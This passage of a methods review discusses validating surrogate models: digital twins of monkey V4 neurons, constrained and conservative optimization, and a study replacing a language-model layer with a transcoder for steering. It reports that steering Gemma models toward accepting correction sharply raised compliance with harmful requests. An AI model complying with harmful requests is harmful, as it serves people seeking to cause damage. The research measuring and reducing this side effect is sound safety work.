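They made images by ordinary gradient ascent and by a method that keeps images more natural, for 90 neurons that both models predicted fairly well. The table gives the average predicted response.

| Scored by | Search guided by | Gradient ascent | Natural-image method |
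|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Separate Gaussian ensemble | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 4.42 | 5.50 |
| Attention | Separate Attention ensemble | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 5.51 | 6.53 |

A second Gaussian ensemble gave the Gaussian model's gradient-ascent images an average score of 11.43, while the Attention model gave them 5.51. Some of this gap is a difference in scale, because the Attention model gives fairly low scores even to images made for Attention models. It is safer to compare scores from the same evaluator. With the Gaussian model as evaluator, the Attention model's images were 39% as effective as images from another Gaussian ensemble. The Gaussian model's images were 73% as effective as images from another Attention ensemble when the Attention model was the evaluator. An evaluator that differed from the original model only in its random seed would not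 have revealed these disagreements.

The scores can't show which model is right, but recordings from real neurons provide some evidence. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also had neurons' responses to 48 MEIs from the same-day V4 experiment described earlier. All 48 had been optimized on the Gaussian model, yet the Attention model predicted the responses better. This would be expected if the search had selected for the Gaussian model's errors. However, the Attention model was also 12% better on ordinary photographs, so it may just be more accurate in general.

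Giving the evaluator a different architecture doesn't remove errors that come from the recordings, because both models learned from the same recordings. A researcher can estimate r on natural held-out data, but r may be much higher on images that break a correlation in the training photographs. An evaluator trained on other kinds of stimulus would be more independent, but it would require extra recording time.

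### Keeping the search near natural images

Researchers can also keep the search away from inputs on which the surrogate is likely to fail. In the two-variable example, natural values of x2 − x1 have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the search must keep this difference within two standard deviations, the faulty surrogate's highest prediction among inputs of length 3 falls from 6.7 to 2.4. The target's output at the chosen input, now about (2.0, 2.2), rises from −1.3 to 2.0. However, the restriction also excludes the target's optimum, (3, 0), where its output is 3.

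The same trade-off applies to images. If a neuron responds most to a pattern that no natural image contains, a search among natural images will miss it.

To restrict the search, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε in the current picture x and removes part of it. The researchers replace this estimate with

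ε − λg,

where g is the direction in which the twin's predicted response rises fastest, scaled to length 1. Each step then makes the picture cleaner and also raises the prediction. A larger λ gives the twin more weight and naturalness less.

The twin has only learned from clean images, so the researchers don't apply it to the noisy picture directly. They first estimate the finished picture,

x̂ = (x − √(1 − s) ε) / √s,

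where s runs from near 0, when x is almost all noise, to near 1, when it is almost finished. The twin's prediction for x̂ supplies the gradient. Neither network needs retraining.

Compared with gradient ascent, this raised the scores from the other architecture by 19% for images made on the Gaussian model and by 24% for those made on the Attention model. It also took 46 seconds per image instead of 219.

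The higher scores don't prove that the images suit the neurons better. Diffusion made the Attention model's images look more like those of the Gaussian model, whose features come from training on natural photographs. The two models may agree more because diffusion adds natural-looking content that both respond to. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues note that such priors can hide a model's biases. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, which predicts human brain responses, leaves its search unconstrained because a picture made under naturalistic constraints may not be faithful to the model. An unconstrained search is therefore better for finding a surrogate's faults, while a constrained search is better for finding images worth showing to an animal.

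Cowley and colleagues tested whether synthesized images drive monkey V4 neurons more strongly than natural images do. For each of 78 neurons in two animals, they chose photographs with high predicted responses from a set of 500,000 and synthesized other images by gradient ascent. In later sessions, the photographs drove the neurons 137% above their average response to random photographs, and the synthesized images drove them 153% above it. The models had predicted stronger responses to the synthesized images, but the two kinds tended to work about equally well. Cowley and colleagues concluded that their models were "overly confident" outside the distribution of natural images.

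For these neurons, the restriction lowered the response by about 6% on average. The true reduction could be larger, because even the unrestricted search may have missed the neurons' real optimum.

Researchers can also compare optimized images with natural ones by eye. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* compares images optimized from several random starting points with the best and worst of 1.2 million photographs for the same V4 neuron. If the same shapes or textures appear in all of them, the optimized images are less likely to result from an isolated fault in the twin.

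Limiting how much of the image a search can alter could also help. Ren and Bashivan analysed three monkeys, and in one of them prediction accuracy fell less on synthetic images than in the other two, possibly because many of that monkey's synthetic images covered a smaller part of the picture. The cause is uncertain because its recorded neurons also responded to places farther from the centre of gaze.

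Researchers can also test the choice of image generator on live neurons. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the firing of a neuron in a macaque guided two searches at once, each using a different image generator. The researchers mixed the images from both searches at random, so changes in the animal's state or the recording would affect both alike. This kind of search doesn't use a surrogate, so surrogate errors can't affect it, but every candidate image takes recording time.

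### Lowering predictions away from the data

Instead of restricting the search, researchers can train the surrogate to give lower predictions where a search would lead. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, for the offline design problems described earlier. Their training loss has the form

½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α( E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ).

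D is the set of known designs x with their scores y. The set μ contains the designs that a search reaches by starting from designs in D and taking several steps that increase the current surrogate's prediction. The first term rewards accuracy on the known designs. The second lowers the predictions for μ relative to those for D, and α sets its strength.

With a linear surrogate, the effect is easy to work out. If its weight vector is w, one uphill step of size η raises the prediction by η‖w‖², so the second term penalizes large weights, much as ridge regression does. On the two-variable data, a moderate penalty would produce roughly

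ŷ = 0.50x1 + 0.45x2.

The surrogate's held-out R² is 0.995. Its highest prediction among inputs of length 3 is 2.0, at about (2.2, 2.0), where the target's output is 2.2. The search finds a good input, and the surrogate slightly underestimates the output there. But the surrogate predicts only 1.5 at the target's optimum, where the output is 3, so the search again misses the best input.

The penalty helps less with ablations. At (0, 2) the target's output is 0 and this surrogate predicts 0.9, which is closer than the faulty surrogate's 4 but still wrong. Conservative training guards against predictions that are too high along the path of a search, but an experimenter who ablates a feature needs the size of the effect, so errors in either direction matter. A low prediction from a conservative surrogate is also ambiguous, since it may reflect the neuron or only the penalty.

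Trabucco and colleagues reported better results than several earlier methods on problems that included protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. More recent work addresses the shortage of data near good designs. *ROOT* (2025) learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones using synthetic functions fitted to the known data, and *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) also trains on synthetic problems. Synthetic functions help only to the extent that they resemble the target function. If the best designs depend on something absent from the known data, neither a penalty nor synthetic data will supply it.

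### Training on the interventions to be used

When researchers know which interventions they will use, they can include them in training. Jacobian matching does this for small changes to a transcoder's input. Robust training seemed to help twins of V4, and Granley and colleagues suggest it might also make their retinal-implant surrogate harder to exploit.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, trained a transcoder for steering itself. Steering a language model toward one behaviour can damage another. The team steered three open chat models toward answers that accept human correction, and on the two Gemma models this made compliance with harmful requests much more common. Their method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and trains it together with a temporary steering vector. The training loss is

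L = L_target + L_protect + L_off.

The three parts have equal weight:

- L_target is low when the steered replacement prefers the answer that accepts correction.
- L_protect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model without steering and the replacement with steering, on harmful requests.
- L_off is the same divergence with steering switched off in the replacement, averaged over the correction questions, the harmful requests and general text.

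After training, the researchers froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector and fitted new ones with three existing methods. Steering could change only the same 256 transcoder features as in training, out of 65,536 in the Gemma models and 131,072 in Llama. The table shows the results for vectors fitted only to the target behaviour. The harmful requests came from three datasets not used in training.

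| Percentage | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance: original, unsteered | 11.4 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| Harmful compliance: original, steered | 42.5 | 20.4 | 35.0 |
| Harmful compliance: replacement, steered | 14.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
| Accepts correction: original, unsteered | 77.1 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| Accepts correction: replacement, unsteered | 78.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
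| Accepts correction: original, steered | 79.7 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| Accepts correction: replacement, steered | 79.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 |

The replacement removed most of the side effect on both Gemma models, and the protection carried over to new sources of harmful requests. On Llama, it added little for a steering method that already has its own protective objective, and the 0.9-point reduction could have been chance. Yu and colleagues steered toward only one preference, at one strength, so the results don't show how the replacement would respond to other interventions.

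The replacement behaves differently from the original even without steering. On Gemma 3 12B, the preference for accepting correction rose from 73.2% to 78.2% before any steering, nearly half of the total rise to 84.1%. This happened even though L_off penalized changes in unsteered behaviour.

It would also be a poor guide to what steering does to the original. L_protect trains the steered replacement to behave like the *unsteered* original on harmful requests. A researcher who steered the replacement of Gemma 3 4B to predict the effect on the original would expect about 14% compliance, when the true figure is 42%. A surrogate meant for prediction would have to learn from the original's steered outputs, with a loss such as

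KL( p_original, steered ‖ p_replacement, steered ).

A developer can still deploy the replacement because it behaves better. The replacement then becomes the system whose safety matters, and the developer has to test it directly.

### Retraining on measured responses

Sometimes researchers can avoid the surrogate. Granley and colleagues rewrote their slow model of retinal implants so that gradient descent could use it directly. The rewrite took considerable effort, but it made the model up to 5,000 times faster, and an encoder trained on it did far better than one trained on the surrogate. Researchers can already run gradient searches and interventions directly on language models. They can't do this with real neurons, so they have to alternate between recording from the neurons and training a surrogate.

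*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), the published version of Cowley and colleagues' V4 study, reports 44 recording sessions from three monkeys, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images per session. The team used the current model to choose some of the images for later sessions and added synthetic "gaudy" images. Training on these images gave better predictions than training on randomly chosen photographs.

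They then used the resulting model, which had 60 million parameters, to predict responses to 12 million photographs, and trained a small network for each neuron on those predictions. Removing the filters that contributed little left compact models about 5,000 times smaller than the large one. The median share of variance explained fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, whereas the same small network trained directly on the recordings reached 0.11. Each compact model is a surrogate of a surrogate, so it can inherit the larger model's errors.

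Later sessions included tests on photographs whose pixels had been changed slightly, by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes designed to raise the predicted response increased the neurons' actual responses by 84%, and changes designed to lower it reduced them by 33%. The compact models therefore predicted well which small changes affect the neurons, which a natural held-out score doesn't measure. Yet the same models were overconfident about fully synthesized images. Choosing training images adaptively had improved their accuracy but had not made their most extreme predictions reliable.

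Cowley and colleagues suggest training surrogates on out-of-distribution images. The training set would still need natural images, because the models that Ren and Bashivan fitted to synthetic images alone predicted almost nothing about naturalistic ones.

### A held-out set of optimized inputs

Measuring a surrogate's accuracy on optimized inputs requires a test set of such inputs with measured responses. Researchers first freeze the surrogate and the search settings, then generate the inputs and store every prediction before measuring any responses. They also have to report the failures. If a search produces ten images and the researchers report only the one that worked best in the animal, selecting that image by its measured response reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

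The test set should cover a range of predicted responses, because an MEI alone tests only the top of that range. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025), a conference abstract, describes altering images until an encoding model predicts a specified response, then testing whether the neuron reaches it. Testing images at several predicted levels can show whether the surrogate is wrong across the whole range or only near the maximum.

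If researchers use optimized inputs for both training and testing, they should put all the inputs from one search in the same set rather than split them at random. Two images from the same search can be almost identical, so a surrogate could do well on one because it trained on the other.

Researchers also need to run a new search and a new test after each round of retraining. Suppose a twin overpredicts a neuron's response to 20 unrelated kinds of pattern, by 5.0 units for the worst, 4.9 for the next and so on down to 3.1, and the neuron barely responds to any of them. The search finds the worst pattern, and the researchers correct that error by measuring the response and adding it to the training data. The error on the old image is then close to zero, but a new search finds the next pattern, where the prediction is still 4.9 units too high. Retesting the old images therefore doesn't show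 how accurate the surrogate will be on the images a new search finds. Retraining can also create new faults, which the old images were not chosen to reveal.

### A protocol for a digital-twin study

If a laboratory uses a digital twin to estimate how selective V4 neurons are, the estimate depends on the size of the predicted responses. Showing that most exciting inputs (MEIs) drive the neurons more strongly than control images therefore isn't enough to validate the estimate.

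The laboratory selects 60 neurons by how consistently they respond to repeated images, regardless of how well the twin predicts them. For each neuron, it generates five optimized images with predicted responses spaced from the neuron's average to the highest the search can reach. It also picks five photographs whose predicted responses match those levels as closely as possible, and gives all the images the same contrast. A twin with a different architecture scores every image. The laboratory then shows the 600 images ten times each, in random order, for a total of 6,000 presentations. Walker and Sinz used the same number to collect the training and test data for their twin.

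Suppose that the twin's highest predictions for optimized images average 5.0 standard deviations of the neurons' natural responses, and the measured responses average 2.6. If the photographs give a regression slope of 0.8, shrinkage lowers the expected response to 4.0. The remaining gap of 1.4 is an error that tests on ordinary photographs did not reveal. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, averaging ten repeats leaves a noise standard deviation of 0.55 per neuron. Averaging over 60 neurons with independent noise reduces this to 0.07, which is too small to explain the gap.

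The laboratory could still report that the optimized images excite the neurons strongly, but it should not calculate selectivity from the raw predictions. If it retrains the twin on these responses, it has to generate new images and record again before claiming the problem is solved.

### A protocol for a steering study

Suppose researchers want to use local replacement models to predict how suppressing groups of features will change a language model's answers. They use a set of development prompts to choose ten feature groups, the layers and four suppression strengths. They then fix these choices and test them on 200 new prompts, half in the original wording and half reworded. Trying several layer ranges and keeping the most effective one is also a search, so it has to happen before this test.

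The test covers 8,000 combinations of feature group, strength and prompt. Each needs two steered runs of the original model, 16,000 in all, plus control runs with randomly chosen features of similar activity. This takes far fewer resources than recording from neurons. The researchers apply each intervention to both models and compare the changes in the answer's log-probability. They make the comparison once with attention patterns frozen in both models and once with attention free in the original, because that is how the original will normally run.

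Correlation ignores scale, so the researchers also compare the replacement's error with the error from predicting no change. If every measured change is half the predicted one, the correlation is 1, but the squared error is the same as if they had predicted no change. The replacement would then help in choosing which group to suppress but not in estimating how much the answer will change.

Each study should report the following beside its natural held-out score:

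| What to report | Digital twin | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Rule for choosing neurons, and how many it excluded | Rule for choosing features, layers and strengths, and how many the researchers tried |
| Search | Starting points, constraints and number of candidates | Development prompts, kept apart from test prompts |
| Distance from natural data | Distance of each image from the training images | Size of each change relative to natural differences between activations |
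| Independent check | Score from a twin with another architecture | Effect that remains when later neurons stay in their natural range |
| Order | Share of neurons for which the optimized image beats the best control | Share of effects with the right sign, and their rank correlation |
| Size | Slope and average error of measured against predicted responses | Error relative to predicting no change, at each strength |
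| Baseline | The same measures for photographs with similar predictions | The same measures for random features, and the surrogate's error without steering |
| Retraining | Results from new images after each round | Results from new prompts and interventions after each round |
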